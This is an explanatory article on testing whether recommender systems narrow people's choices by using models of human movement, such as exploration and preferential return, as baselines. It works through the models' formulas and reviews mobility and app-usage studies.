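# Using models of human movement to test whether recommender systems narrow people's choices

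## What it means for a recommender to narrow someone's choices

A recommender system is software that ranks items, such as songs, products, videos, news posts or places to eat, for each person who uses a service. It usually learns the ranking from the past behaviour of that person and everyone else on the service. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) reports that some people thought recommenders helped customers discover new products, while others thought they only made popular products more popular.

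To tell whether a recommender has narrowed one person's choices, a researcher would have to know what that person would have chosen without it, which nobody can observe directly. Research on human movement offers a stand-in. People in a city also split their time between familiar places and new ones, and simple models capture how that balance shifts over time.

### How a feed gets made

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how videos are recommended on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the system cuts a pool of billions of videos down to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the video. The predictions draw on an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises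 the user's tastes based on their past behaviour. The system combines the predictions into one score, using weights the platform sets to suit its business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 top-scoring videos to the phone. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches around 120 of them for five seconds or more.

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, found that Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, X and Reddit also follow the same sequence of selecting, ranking and assembling. At the assembly step, a platform may override the scores, for instance to stop one creator's posts from appearing back to back.

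The reactions that go into the score are collectively called engagement. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the word for any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. A company wants revenue and users who are still around next year, but it has no good way to trace either back to the decision to show a particular video. A click or a completed view arrives within seconds, so engineers rank items by how likely the person is to react and hope that the long-term goals follow.

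The reaction a company chooses to rank by makes a difference. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until about 2012, and creators responded with misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. *Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the switch both to watch time being a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing and to its converting more directly into advertising. X's published code predicts 15 kinds of reaction, including blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Companies also tune feeds for session length and the number of return visits per day.

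None of these targets measures how many different things a person chooses. A repetitive feed and a varied one score equally well if they hold attention equally well. Platforms even have a commercial reason to vary the feed. Edelson (2025) points out in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that showing people unfamiliar material lets a platform learn about interests they have not yet displayed, at the risk of boring or annoying them. Whether optimising for engagement narrows anyone's choices is therefore an empirical question.

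People also may not want what they choose under such a system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected.

### The feedback loop

Recommenders keep learning after launch. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, in which a recommender trains on people's choices and then influences their next choices, which become data for the next round of training. On some services, each round is very short. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that trains on users' reactions as they arrive.

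Because of this loop, the data no longer reflect only people's tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) named this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Someone may have played a song because they loved it, or because it was at the top of the screen. A platform that ignores the difference trains its system partly on choices that the system itself influenced.

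In one version of the loop, the recommender increasingly favours items that are already popular. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (Bhadury, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Google, describes this on a short-video platform. The system shows popular videos and users watch them, which gives the model many positive examples of those videos. The model keeps getting better at recognising them but stays poor at judging new uploads and niche material, so the system shows the popular ones even more.

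Choices can also narrow over a single person's history with a recommender. If the system underrates a user's interest in some category, it seldom shows that category, so the user has few chances to react to it and the system gets almost no evidence that its estimate is wrong. Luo and her co-authors studied what happened when a platform temporarily changed what it showed. For about a week in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The change applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen tenth of users, and for each user it ended once the first such video appeared. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

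Luo and colleagues attribute this to retraining. In their account, some users had an interest in celebrity videos that the system had barely tested, their reactions revealed it, and later feeds carried more of the same. Random assignment provides strong evidence for the increase itself, but the retraining explanation is an inference from the persistence of the effect and changes in the mix of later feeds. Still, it is hard to see how a single clip could otherwise have had such a large effect. The result also shows that the loop can widen a feed as well as narrow it, since it can keep a category out of sight for months and then bring it in after one unplanned exposure.

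### Five things "narrowing" can mean

Take a music listener, and count each play as one choice and each artist as one item. (The level of detail matters. Someone who plays forty new songs by five old favourites is exploring songs and not artists.)

The simplest kind of narrowing is a fall in the number of distinct items. For example, a listener might play 20 artists in a hundred plays instead of 30. The new-item rate, which is the share of plays that go to artists the listener has never played before, can fall to zero even if the listener still plays all 30. Choices can also become more uneven, so that one of the 30 artists gets half the plays. Or the artists can become more alike, as when all 30 come from one genre. Detecting this last change requires a measure of similarity, such as genre labels, because counting items won't show it.

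The last meaning is that different listeners may converge on the same artists, regardless of how many each one listens to. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. Two listeners with 30 artists each and 10 in common have 50 between them, so their index is 10/50, or 0.2.

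Researchers have often blurred these meanings. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and built a taxonomy because the vocabulary was so fragmented. They separate effects on individuals from effects on items and on the system as a whole. They class "filter bubble" as an individual effect, in which what a person sees matches what that person already likes or believes. This is closest to sameness of content, and it can occur even when a person sees a long list of distinct items.

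The distinctions matter because individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Fleder and Hosanagar's work is the standard reference for one such case, in which a recommender leads each customer to products that are new to that customer but leads all of them to the same products, so individual variety rises while the shop's total sales become more concentrated. *Engagement Diversity Connection* reports the reverse from a randomised experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations personalised from their music history, and others got the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalisation made each user's podcast listening less diverse and the listening of all users together more diverse. Someone could therefore cite either study as evidence that recommenders reduce diversity or that they increase it, depending on whether they mean individual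 or collective diversity.

The same split appears in movement data. *Indigenization of Urban Mobility* (2014) compared where natives and non-natives of several cities checked in. Non-natives' visits, added together, were more concentrated on a few locations, but individual natives were more likely to check in at the same places repeatedly.

When studying one person's choices, it is clearest to use "narrowing" only for a drop in the number of distinct items or in the new-item rate, and to call unevenness, similarity and convergence by their own names. Models of human movement predict how many different places a person visits and how often the next one is new, but not whether two cafés resemble each other.

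### Measuring unevenness: the Gini coefficient

Unevenness still needs a definition, because many studies of recommenders report it as their measure of individual diversity. The usual choice is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Let *S* be the number of distinct items a person has chosen, $w_i$ the number of times they chose item *i*, and $\bar{w}$ the average number of choices per item. Then

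$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |w_i - w_j|}{2S^2\,\bar{w}}$$

The numerator adds up, over every ordered pair of items, the difference in how often the person chose the two. The denominator scales the result so that it runs from 0, when every item gets the same number of choices, towards 1, when one item out of many gets nearly all of them.

Suppose a listener plays twelve tracks in January, three by each of four artists. Every difference between the artists' play counts is zero, so *G* = 0. In February the listener again plays twelve tracks, seven by one artist and one each by five others. Now *S* = 6 and the average is 2. The favourite has 6 more plays than each of the others, and each of those five pairs counts twice, so the numerator is 2 × 5 × 6 = 60. The denominator is 2 × 36 × 2 = 144, and *G* is about 0.42.

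Did this listener's choices narrow? The number of distinct artists went up from four to six, and at least two of February's artists had not appeared in January. By the Gini coefficient, though, diversity fell. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. (A listener who plays only one artist all month gets a *G* of 0, which ought to discourage anyone from treating an even spread as a wide one.)

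Researchers apply the same formula to whole platforms by replacing one person's counts with the total number of times everyone chose each item. *The reinforcing influence of recommendations on global diversification* (2011) uses it this way to track whether a few items come to dominate after repeated rounds of recommendation. This collective Gini coefficient describes the market but does not show whether any particular person's list got shorter.

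### Why a decline proves nothing by itself

A person's new-item rate on any service falls over time, even without a recommender. Their first choice is always new, but a year later they have favourites and have already found a good part of what suits them. Similarly, a newcomer to a city tries a different café every day in the first week and has a regular one by the third month.

If a listener's new-artist rate drops from 40% in the first month to 10% in the twelfth, the cause could be a recommender that narrows choices or ordinary habit. The listening log seldom helps to tell which. As Pedreschi and colleagues note, the available data typically record what users chose, but not what the system had recommended to them beforehand or how often the platform retrained it. A randomised experiment could distinguish the two causes, but it requires access to a platform's users and its recommender,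 and outsiders rarely get either.

The same ambiguity can arise even in simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners who follow a recommender with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise choose by a rule that mixes popularity, personal history and some exploration. Over two simulated years, the average individual Gini coefficient, which measures how uneven a person's choices are, rose at every adoption rate. They attribute the rise to the feedback loop. But the adoption rates they ran include zero, at which no simulated user ever takes a recommendation. If the result holds there too, the rule for independent choice must have caused the rise in that case. A trend that also appears without recommendations is not evidence that the recommender narrows choices, whether the measure is unevenness, as here, or the new-item rate.

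Comparing people with their own earlier selves assumes a flat baseline, on which the new-item rate would have stayed at 40%. A usable baseline has to include the decline that would happen without the recommender, so that we can test whether the observed rate falls faster. If a listener's rate has fallen to 10% by the twelfth month and a good model of the listener predicts 10%, the model accounts for the whole decline. If the model predicts 18%, the eight-point shortfall is a sign of narrowing. If it predicts 6%, the listener is exploring more than expected, and the raw decline from 40% wrongly suggested narrowing.

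A recommender optimised for engagement may get someone to play twice as much music, which takes them through their period of discovery in half the time. Their new-item rate will then fall sooner, even if the recommender never moved a choice from a new artist to an old one, and their count of distinct artists will rise faster. The comparison therefore has to hold the number of choices fixed, rather than the number of months.

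In the exploration and preferential return model of human movement, the more places a person has already visited, the less likely their next move is to take them somewhere new. Otherwise, they return to a place they know, most often one of those they have visited most.

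## How the exploration and preferential return model works

The exploration and preferential return (EPR) model was developed to correct an older model of travel, the random walk, in which a person chooses each step without regard to where they have been before. Studies of banknotes and mobile phones had found many short trips and a few very long ones, which suggested that people might be random walkers with an unusual mix of step lengths. In *Modelling the scaling properties of human mobility*, Song, Koren and colleagues (2010) compared the predictions of such walks with phone records, found that three were wrong, and proposed two rules of behaviour to correct all three.

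### What random walks get wrong

The evidence came from two sets of records. The larger covers three million anonymised mobile-phone users for a year. Each time someone made or received a call, the operator logged the tower that carried it. A "place" is therefore a tower's reception area, which can be a few hundred metres to a few kilometres across, so two cafés on the same street count as one place. The smaller set covers 1,000 people who had signed up for a location-based service, but it gives their position every hour for two weeks.

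The records did show the mix of short and long steps. The probability of a jump of length Δr fell off as Δr^−(1+α), with α about 0.55, up to a limit of around 100 km, roughly as far as anyone can travel in an hour. The probability of staying in one place for a time Δt fell off similarly, as Δt^−(1+β), with β = 0.8 ± 0.1, up to about 17 hours. A random walk with these two distributions gives definite predictions about where a person goes over a year.

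The number of distinct places a person visits, *S*, grew more slowly in the phone records than a random walk predicts. The random walk predicts growth with time as $t^{0.8}$, but the records showed growth as $t^{\mu}$, with μ = 0.6 ± 0.02. Over a period ten times as long, the random walk gives more than six times as many places, while the measured exponent gives about four times as many.

A random walker also ends up visiting everywhere about equally often, whereas people have favourites. Their visits follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the *k*-th most visited place falls as $k^{-\zeta}$. The measured exponent ζ was 1.2 ± 0.1, so a person's top place gets about 2.3 times as many visits as the second and nearly 16 times as many as the tenth.

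The random walk's last and most obvious failure is that it predicts people will drift too far from where they started. With these jumps and waits, the average squared distance from the starting point should grow roughly as the cube of time, but in the records it grew more slowly than the logarithm of time. People go home at night, and the random walk doesn't include this tendency to return.

### One step of the model

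EPR keeps a list of the *S* places a person has visited so far, with a count of visits to each. The person waits for a time drawn from the measured distribution of waits and then moves. With probability

$$P_{\text{new}} = \rho S^{-\gamma}$$

the move is an exploration. The model draws a distance from the measured distribution of jumps, picks a direction at random and sends the person somewhere new, which raises *S* by one. Otherwise the person returns to a place on the list, and each place's chance of selection equals its share of past visits.

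Suppose someone has made 20 visits to four places: ten to home, six to the office, three to a gym and one to a café. With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.21, the probability that they go somewhere new next is 0.6 × 4^−0.21, or about 45%. The remaining 55% is split among the four places in proportion to past visits (10:6:3:1), which gives home about 28% and the café about 3%. If the person does go somewhere new, the number of places visited, *S*, rises to five and the probability of going somewhere new on the following move drops to 43%.

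The parameter ρ is the chance of exploring when the person knows only one place. The parameter γ sets how quickly that chance falls as the number of known places, *S*, grows. At γ = 0.21, each doubling of *S* cuts the chance by about 14%. If γ were zero, the chance would stay at ρ, so someone with ρ = 0.6 would still try new places on 60% of moves after ten years in the same town.

Song and colleagues used the hourly records to test both rules directly. They measured how often users added a place at each value of *S* and found γ = 0.21 ± 0.02. They also found that the probability of returning to a place matched its share of earlier visits. Each user had a separate ρ, and these values were roughly normally distributed with a mean of about 0.6. Testing the rules directly gives better evidence than a good fit to the final totals, since many rules can produce similar totals.

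γ is hard to interpret as a measure of curiosity, though, because a person's list of visited places is empty when recording begins. Even their home counts as new the first time it appears. Part of the early decline in exploration therefore occurs because the list is filling up with places the person already visited regularly. The same would happen if a listener with twenty years of musical habits opened a new streaming account.

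### How fast the list grows

Each move adds one place with probability $P_{\text{new}}$ and none otherwise. If *n* is the number of moves, then on average

$$\frac{dS}{dn} = \rho S^{-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $S^{\gamma}$ and integrating, with *S* near zero at the start, gives

$$\frac{S^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma} = \rho n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S(n) = \left[(1+\gamma)\,\rho\, n\right]^{1/(1+\gamma)}.$$

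With the measured γ, the exponent 1/(1+γ) is about 0.83. (Starting from one place instead of zero adds less than half a place to the total after 100 moves.)

The formula gives an average, and two people with identical parameters will differ by luck. Ashkenazi, de Guinea and colleagues (2026), in *A greedy nearest-neighbor approach to quantify site revisitation*, a study of ravens that uses the same model, give the standard deviation of *S* as $\sqrt{S/(1+2\gamma)}$. For ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.21, the two formulas produce these figures:

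| Moves so far | Distinct places (*S*) | Chance that the next move is to a new place | Standard deviation of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 29% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 19% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1,550 | 13% | 33 |

The new-place rate falls by about a third with every tenfold increase in moves, but it never reaches zero, so the list of visited places keeps growing. If a music listener followed the same rule with the same parameters, their new-artist rate would fall from 29% to 19% between the hundredth play and the thousandth, even without a recommender.

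This rate is lower than *S* divided by *n*, the share of all moves so far that went somewhere new, though the two are easy to confuse. After 1,000 moves, the share is 23% and the current rate is 19%. In the model, the current rate stays at 1/(1+γ), or 83%, of the share. Comparing a listener's recent rate with their lifetime share would therefore show a drop of about a sixth, even if their behaviour fitted the model perfectly.

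The lower rows also assume that the same rule holds for totals, such as 1,550 places, far beyond the range in which anyone had tested it. The two-week records used to estimate γ reach only about 100 distinct places, and 89% of users in the year-long records had visited fewer than 148.

Even within that range, the total depends heavily on ρ. Song and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 in most of their simulations, which did not matter for their purpose because ρ does not affect the exponents they wanted to explain. But it does change the number of places visited. At ρ = 0.1, a person reaches about 53 places after 1,000 moves instead of 231. The uncertainty in γ matters much less, since values from 0.19 to 0.23 give between about 215 and 250 places. Estimating how many places a particular person will visit therefore requires that person's own ρ, because the exponent determines only the shape of the curve.

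### Why to count choices and not days

To recover the growth of *S* with calendar time, the model has to bring in the waits. When β is below 1, a few very long waits account for much of the time that passes. The chance that a wait exceeds Δt falls as Δt^−β, so the longest of *n* waits is around $n^{1/\beta}$, and the total time *t* grows in the same way. Turned round, *n* grows as $t^{\beta}$. Putting that into the formula for *S* gives

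$$S \propto t^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\beta}{1+\gamma}.$$

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.21, μ is about 0.66. Song and colleagues report 0.67 ± 0.07, which is compatible with the measured 0.6, though the uncertainty in β makes this test fairly easy to pass.

The step from moves to time is also the weakest part of the derivation. It assumes that waits can be arbitrarily long, but the measured waits stop at about 17 hours. With this cap, elapsed time eventually becomes proportional to the number of moves, and μ should climb towards 0.83 as the records get longer. But Song and colleagues fitted a single exponent of 0.6 to the whole year. *Towards a Statistical Physics of Human Mobility* (2012) reports a growth exponent of 0.53 and rejects EPR for its own data, because the model did not fit the measured distribution of activity times. Neither problem affects the formula for *S* as a function of *n*,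 which contains no waiting times.

People also differ in how often they move, or at least in how often their moves get recorded. Hazarie, Barbosa and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the role of spatial constraints in the differences and similarities*, compared two sources of location check-ins, BrightKite, with about 43,000 users, and Weeplaces, with about 16,000. Plotted against calendar time, distinct places grew with an exponent of 0.4 in the first and 0.7 in the second. That looks like a large difference in curiosity. Plotted against the number of check-ins, both exponents were about 0.85, close to EPR's 0.83. (Web-browsing histories in the same study moved from 0.5 to 0.8.)

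Hazarie and colleagues suggest that Weeplaces users discovered places faster because Foursquare, the service that supplied their check-ins, rewarded them for discovering places. If so, the rewards seem to have raised the number of check-ins more than the share made at new places. A researcher who counted new places by the month would have concluded that the service made people more exploratory.

### Why favourites stay favourites

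The return rule explains Zipf's law. Let $m_i$ be the number of visits to place *i*. A move goes to that place if the person does not explore and then picks it from the list, so

$$\frac{dm_i}{dn} = (1-P_{\text{new}})\,\frac{m_i}{n}.$$

After many moves, $P_{\text{new}}$ becomes small enough to ignore. The number of visits to a place is then $m_i = n/n_i$, where $n_i is the move on which the person first visited it. By the thousandth move, a place discovered on the tenth has had about 100 visits, and a place discovered on the hundredth has had about ten. The *k*-th most visited place is therefore the *k*-th one discovered. Since *S* grows as $n^{1/(1+\gamma)}$, that discovery happened around move $k^{1+\gamma}$, so visit frequency falls as $k^{-(1+\gamma)}$. The predicted Zipf exponent, $1+\gamma$, is 1.21, close to the measured value of 1.2.

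Dropping $P_{\text{new}}$ is a rough approximation, since the table shows it is still 13% after 10,000 moves. But Song and colleagues also simulated the model, and the results supported the exponent. When they changed the return rule so that every known place was equally likely to be revisited, visit frequencies no longer followed Zipf's law.

As the list of places a person has visited gets longer, it fills up with places they have visited only once or twice, and their visits become more uneven. An exact Zipf curve with exponent 1.2 has a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 over 35 places and 0.79 over 231. A person's visits can therefore become steadily more uneven without a recommender, even while the number of places they know grows more than sixfold.

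Ashkenazi and colleagues consider a general version of the return rule, in which the probability of returning to a place is proportional to its visit count raised to some power. The original rule uses a power of 1. In the long run, any higher power sends practically every visit to a single favourite, and any lower power leaves no strong favourite. They tracked two raven species near the Dead Sea by GPS and found that visits to the top three sites grew as a power of exactly 1 would predict. Song and colleagues had described this kind of recurrent behaviour as unique to humans. The raven findings are evidence against that claim, and they make it less likely that the rule depends on specifically human circumstances such as having a job or renting a home.

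The same habit also explains why people drift only slowly from their starting point. A jump to a new place begins wherever the person is, which is usually at or near a favourite place. The new places therefore cluster around the old favourites, and the person's range expands very slowly.

### Choosing which new place to visit

In the original model, an explorer picks a distance and a random direction on an empty plane, regardless of what is at the destination. Pappalardo, Simini and colleagues (2015), in *Returners and explorers dichotomy in human mobility*, found that this sends simulated people too far. They measured each person's radius of gyration, the typical distance between the places a person visits and the centre of those places, then recalculated it using only the *k* most visited places. In phone records from 67,000 people, four places were enough to account for the radius of half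 the population, compared with about 60 for people simulated with EPR.

Their remedy, known as d-EPR (the *d* stands for density), borrows the gravity model from transport research. When a person at place *i* explores, the probability of choosing place *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{d_i d_j}{r_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ measure how popular the two places are with everyone, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between them and *N* scales the probabilities. A place twice as popular but twice as far away is half as likely to attract the visit. This change brought the number of places needed down from about 60 to about nine, which is much closer to four but still more than double.

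In *Human mobility modelling*, Pappalardo, Rinzivillo and Simini (2016) tested d-EPR, the density version of EPR, by simulating 50,000 people for three months. They used the 2010 values of ρ and γ and measured each phone tower's popularity by its number of calls. For a fair comparison, they also ran a version of the original EPR that kept people inside the same country. d-EPR came close to the real distributions of travel range and of visits per place, but the confined EPR did not, so the national border alone could not account for the improvement.

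The density version, d-EPR, keeps the same probability of exploring, $P_{\text{new}} = \rho S^{-\gamma}$, so the formula for distinct places still holds, at least until someone starts to run out of places. But strangers tend to discover the same popular places, because popularity guides every exploration. If people choose music or videos in a similar way, they will converge on hits even without a recommender, and plain EPR would be a poor baseline for measuring that convergence. Vasan, Karsai and Barabási (2024), in *Human mobility in the metaverse*, had to add a popularity rule of this kind to reproduce the crowding they saw in a virtual world, where the top 1% of locations drew 94% of visitors.

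The d-EPR model uses each place's popularity, measured beforehand, as a fixed input. It does not explain how a place became popular, and simulated visits do not make a place more popular. Pappalardo, Rinzivillo and Simini left the feedback from visits to popularity for later work.

*Universal model of individual and population mobility on diverse spatial scales* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents a rival model with no separate decision to explore. Each destination starts with an attractiveness that depends on the population there and in the surrounding area. The model multiplies this by 1 + λ/*r* if the destination was the *r*-th one the person discovered. In the paper's Chinese check-in data λ was 35, so a person's first city became 36 times as attractive as it would have been unvisited, and the second 18.5 times. With λ as its only parameter, the model reproduced both the slowing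 growth of distinct places and a roughly Zipf-like pattern of visits in four countries. EPR's success with the same two patterns therefore does not show that people first decide whether to explore and then where to go.

### What the model leaves out

Song and colleagues acknowledged that EPR leaves out the daily and weekly cycles in people's movements and the order in which they visit places. If a shop lies between the office and home, people tend to visit the three in sequence, but in the model, the choice of which place to return to doesn't depend on what is on the way.

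Later versions add a timetable. *Data-driven generation of spatio-temporal routines in human mobility* (Pappalardo and Simini, 2017) uses real records to learn how to generate a diary of the hours when a person keeps to their routine and the hours when they break it. The simulation then uses d-EPR only for the breaks. *Emergent regularity of walking patterns* (Lin, Hendrick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler timetable to model walking in Swiss cities. With a fixed probability, the next stop is work during working hours or home at other times. Otherwise, EPR chooses the next stop.

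When people follow a schedule, ρ reflects their obligations as well as their willingness to explore. If the schedule dictates half of a person's moves, only the other half can lead anywhere new, so the overall exploration rate halves even though the person is just as adventurous in their free time. The 2010 estimate of 0.6 comes from all movements together, including commutes. People don't have to play particular songs at set times, which is one reason not to apply that estimate to music.

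The model also treats a person's places as one ungrouped list, whereas real trips form clusters. Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Switching exploration modes in human mobility*, studied GPS records from about two million Americans and measured how cleanly each person's network of trips separates into groups of places. The median score was 0.66 in the data and 0.28 in EPR, which tends to produce a single cluster around home. They came close to the real figure with a model in which people switch between exploring within a cluster and travelling between clusters, with a separate γ for each. The γ within clusters was about the same for everyone, while the γ between clusters was lower for people who ranged more widely, and fitting a single γ to a person's whole history mixes the two.

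EPR counts a visit from last year the same as one from yesterday, so a place discovered early keeps its lead indefinitely, even if the person moved away years ago. Hazarie and colleagues found that people are especially likely to return to places they visited recently, which EPR doesn't capture. Some extensions add a rule for these returns.

The largest gap is that the model doesn't explain why γ should be about 0.2. Song and colleagues took the value from data, as they did the distributions of jumps and waits. *A Simple Walk Model for Reproducing Power Laws in Human mobility* (2025) objects that some of EPR's power laws are built in. The objection is fair for these inputs, but it applies less to Zipf's exponent, which follows from γ and the return rule and which the researchers could check against a separate measurement.

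Attempts to derive the decline in exploration from something more basic have had mixed results. In *Distance from home matters*, Ghasemi Nezhadhaghighi, Khalili and colleagues (2026) simulated people who choose each destination by comparing its distance from home with their current distance from home. Exploration fell as a power of the number of places visited, but with an exponent near 0.8 in the setting that best reproduced realistic trip lengths. Other settings gave smaller exponents but no longer produced realistic trip lengths. Hazarie and colleagues did better by simulating people who weigh the benefit of a new destination against that of the current one and consider only a limited set of options at a time. Their model matched the measured growth in the number of distinct places visited without a built-in return rule, but only after they tuned its parameters to fit.

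γ may not have a single value. Ashkenazi and colleagues fitted it at 0.72 for fan-tailed ravens, which feed at predictable tourist sites, and 0.37 for brown-necked ravens, which forage across scattered waste. They suggest that the food supply could explain the difference even if the birds' minds do not differ. Vasan and colleagues found values from 0.07 to 0.41 in virtual settings. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016) reports that the number of places a person discovers in the physical world grows with an exponent that differs from person to person. If γ depends partly on what is available and how it is laid out, a catalogue of songs or apps will have its own value, which researchers will have to measure.

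## How people are sorted into explorers and keepers

People differ in how readily they try new places. The EPR model represents this with a separate ρ for each person, while other researchers sort people into types. Types could help in judging recommenders, because someone who seldom tries anything new will choose from a short list of items with or without a recommender. But researchers define these types by two quite different measurements, and they use the word "explorer" with both.

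### Classes based on distance

Pappalardo and colleagues, who proposed the density version of EPR, sorted travellers by how much of their range comes from a few favourite places. They measured range by the radius of gyration, which they also used to test EPR. If a person has made $n_i$ visits to the place at position $\mathbf{r}_i$, and *N* visits in all, the radius is

$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{cm}|^2}$$

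where $\mathbf{r}_{cm}$ is the average position of all *N* visits. The *k*-radius counts only the *k* most visited places. In the rule as *Returners and explorers dichotomy in the face of natural hazards* gives it, a person is a *k*-returner if the *k*-radius is more than half the full radius, and a *k*-explorer if it is less. With *k* = 2, the two places are usually home and work.

The evidence for two classes, rather than a continuous range, is that the ratio of the two radii clusters near 0 and near 1, both in phone records and in GPS tracks of about 46,000 cars in central Italy. The proportion of people in each class depends on the data and on *k*, since everyone becomes a returner once *k* is large enough. The car records contained more returners than explorers at every *k*, possibly because they missed long trips by train or plane.

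A single long trip can decide someone's class. Suppose a person makes 60 visits to home, 39 to an office 10 km away and one to a town 300 km away in the same direction. The full radius is about 30 km and the two-place radius is about 5 km, so this person is a two-explorer, even though 99 of the 100 visits are to two places. By contrast, someone who works 30 km from home and tries a different café next to the office every lunchtime is a two-returner.

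Songs and apps have no coordinates, so they have no radius of gyration. A researcher could define the distance between two songs by their similarity, but a person's class would then describe how varied their taste is, and would depend on the similarity measure. A classification that works for both places and apps has to use counts instead of distances.

### A constant number of regular places

In *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, Laura Alessandretti and her co-authors counted the places that people visit regularly, using four sets of records lasting from 10 to 24 months. Most of the roughly 40,000 people were users of Sony's Lifelog app, and the others included 850 Danish students. A place counted as regular if the person visited it at least twice in a 20-week window and spent more than 10 minutes a week there on average. A person's capacity is the number of their regular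 places. The researchers moved the window forward one week at a time and noted which places entered and left the set.

Average capacity stayed at about 25 places, after a correction for gaps in the records. Over a year, the number of new regular places people added was 1.25 to 2 times their capacity, depending on the data set, and they dropped about as many. Someone with 25 places would therefore add roughly 30 to 50 a year. Most of the turnover was among minor places, and people seldom replaced the ones where they spent more than 48 hours a week.

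In the long run, a newly discovered place had a 7% to 20% chance of joining the set of regular places, depending on the data. Capacity and its turnover therefore leave out most of what the new-item rate counts.

EPR reproduces the constant capacity but not the turnover, because old visits count as much as recent ones. Alessandretti and colleagues gave simulated people a limited memory, so only visits from the last 200 days affected where they returned. This version matched both patterns, at least qualitatively. Plain EPR can therefore serve as a baseline for how many distinct items a person has chosen, but almost anyone's set of regular items would look unusually changeable by comparison.

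### From phone contacts to apps

The names "keeper" and "explorer" come from research on friendships. Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013), in *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, analyzed 19 months of phone calls among about 20 million people. They studied the middle seven months and used the six months on either side to check whether contacts had really begun or lapsed. For each person, they divided the number of new contacts by the average number of active ones. The typical ratio was 0.75. Keepers, whose ratio was below 0.2, kept 90% of their contacts through the seven months, while explorers, whose ratio was above 2, kept 52%.

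*Strategies and limitations in app usage and human mobility* (De Nadai, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to apps and places. Its data came from an Android app that reports people's phone use to them and, with their consent, logs what they open and where they are. The data cover six months, ending in July 2018, in one European country. The paper describes its sample as 400,000 people, and 383,422 had usable location records, but its app results are based on the 92,943 who had usable app records.

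The researchers counted only apps that were open on the screen. Earlier studies had often used network traffic, which includes apps running in the background. The researchers also excluded launches shorter than a second and apps from outside the Google Play Store. They treated each app as one item, whatever the person watched or read in it. They defined a place as somewhere the person stopped for at least 15 minutes, and merged stops less than about 50 metres apart.

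A person's app capacity, *C*, is the number of apps they used at least twice in a 20-week window. For places, the study kept the extra requirement of 10 minutes a week. Moving the window forward gives *A*, the number of items that enter the set, and *D*, the number that leave it. The quantity that sorts people is

$$R = \frac{\langle A\rangle}{\langle C\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all of a person's windows. Explorers are the fifth of people with the highest *R*, and keepers are the fifth with the lowest. A fifth of people are explorers by definition, then, however much or little everyone explores, which is awkward for anyone trying to detect a change.

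Because *R* is relative to capacity, an explorer does not necessarily adopt more items than other people. Someone with ten regular apps who adds one at every second step of the window has an *R* of 0.05. Someone with 50 regular apps who adds one at every step adopts twice as many, but has an *R* of only 0.02.

*R* also excludes anything a person tries only once. A listener who plays a new artist every day and never goes back to any of them would have a high new-item rate but an *R* of zero, and so would be classed as a keeper. A recommender could start or stop supplying these one-off novelties without changing the person's class.

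The threshold for a "regular" app, two launches in 20 weeks, is so low that nearly every app people opened seems to have met it. *Understanding Individual Behaviour*, a follow-up by De Nadai, Lepri and Oliver, puts average capacity at around 27 apps and 25 places, but the average person in the 2019 study opened only about 27 different apps in six months.

### How often explorers and keepers adopt something new

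According to De Nadai and colleagues, app explorers adopt a new regular app about every 28 weeks, and place explorers adopt a new regular place about every 17 weeks. In the published paper, the researchers say only that keepers do this much more slowly. The preprint, *Apps, Places and People* (De Nadai, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019), gives the keepers' intervals as 500 weeks for an app and 181 weeks for a place.

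Each of the four intervals is 20 weeks divided by the average number of additions each time the window moved. For app explorers, 20/0.72 is about 28 weeks. The 500-week interval, nearly ten years, is an extrapolation from six months of data, based on an average of 0.04 additions.

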